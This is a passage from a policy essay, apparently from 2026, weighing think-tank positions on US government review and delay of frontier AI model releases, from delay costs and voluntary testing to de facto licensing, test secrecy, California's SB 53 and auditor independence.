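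Castro's estimate of the cost of delay relies on unusually slow precedents. He cites aircraft safety reviews that take five to nine years, whereas the main federal proposals of 2026 would have allowed 30 to 90 days. The FDA needed only 21 days to review a COVID-19 vaccine in public. He could reasonably answer that short reviews tend to get longer, because a regulator gets more blame for a disaster it allowed than for a useful product it delayed. A statutory time limit would reduce that risk but could also produce rushed approvals.

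His argument about foreign competition is stronger. If people can download an equally capable model from abroad, delaying an American one hurts its customers and protects almost nobody. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled more expensive American systems, and Trump's adviser David Sacks said demands for government approval were holding the United States back. A delay is still useful, though, if no equivalent is available yet and someone uses the time to repair vulnerable systems. Reviewers should have to consider which equivalent models are already available, and end a delay once it no longer protects anyone.

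Castro prefers more money for CAISI, voluntary testing and better cybersecurity. He also saw a weakness in voluntary testing, because nobody had settled what the government could do after it got access. He feared that officials would use government contracts to control releases, but they used export controls instead.

The Cato Institute shares his dislike of FDA-style approval but considers the White House's approach worse in some ways. The FDA at least has to make technical decisions about specific risks, under a statute and with some oversight by Congress. Cato wants Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks. Its argument depends more on whether companies can predict what the government will do than on whether harm can be reversed.

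Cato goes too far when it says the June withdrawal showed that companies that refuse the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part in government testing, and reportedly refused a request to pause. This is arguably a more damaging criticism of the system, because a company that shared its model early still had no assurance about what would happen next.

### Licensing without rules

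The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the federal framework "voluntary" in name only. It argues that the order, the withdrawal and the limits on GPT-5.6 together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. OpenAI behaved much as if a statute required it to wait for permission, though none did.

Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a lasting system. But when officials ask later developers to wait, those developers will know what happened to Anthropic, so the government may not need to issue many formal orders.

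The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models. It cites ordinary administrative law as a precedent, under which agencies give reasons for their decisions and companies can challenge those decisions in court. It also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. To illustrate the danger of secret rules, it imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election but denies it to the Democratic National Committee.

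Just Security compares the June order with export controls on chips and with a compact that offered universities privileged access to federal money if they accepted new obligations. In each case, the government gains influence by controlling access to something valuable. The article, which does not discuss the withdrawal, predicted that leading AI companies might welcome the arrangement because it could keep out smaller rivals. The exclusion of most open-source developers from the preview fits this prediction, but the treatment of Anthropic, one of the leading companies, does not.

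The government's best argument for secrecy is that publishing its cyber tests would reveal which attacks it cannot stop and let developers train their models to pass. That justifies keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps the exact thresholds, but not withholding how long a review lasts, who qualifies as a trusted partner or how a company can appeal. An urgent threat might require officials to act before they can disclose the evidence, but they could publish the legal basis immediately and show the details to a judge in private.

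Written rules have wide support. Sexton, Cato and the Center for American Progress all want Congress to act, though they disagree about how much power it should give the government. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Publishing evidence and verifying it

The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, *Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November, starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Its answer is the "trust but verify" approach of California's 2025 expert report, under which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check the evidence.

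Securities law is the closest of the older precedents, and it also works without an agreed definition of a safe product. The approach relies instead on someone having time to learn from the evidence and act on it. The break-ins of 2026 were recoverable and have already led to new bills. After the release of a contagious disease designed with a model's help, there might not be a second chance to regulate.

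The report answers this objection well by pointing out that stricter rules need the same evidence. A regulator can hardly set a threshold for dangerous hacking without results from many models and incidents. The report does not present SB 53 as sufficient, and it recommends that California strengthen independent testing, get better information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Its approach is therefore compatible with later approval rules. It is uncertain how long a government can safely spend collecting evidence before it adopts them.

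The reliability of a review also depends on who conducts it. California has passed a law, SB 813, to certify independent verification organizations, but a certified auditor may still go easy on a developer that pays it. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, while only neutral funders would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would reduce one conflict of interest, but evaluators would still need guaranteed access to models. Developers now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it to an evaluator whose last report they disliked.
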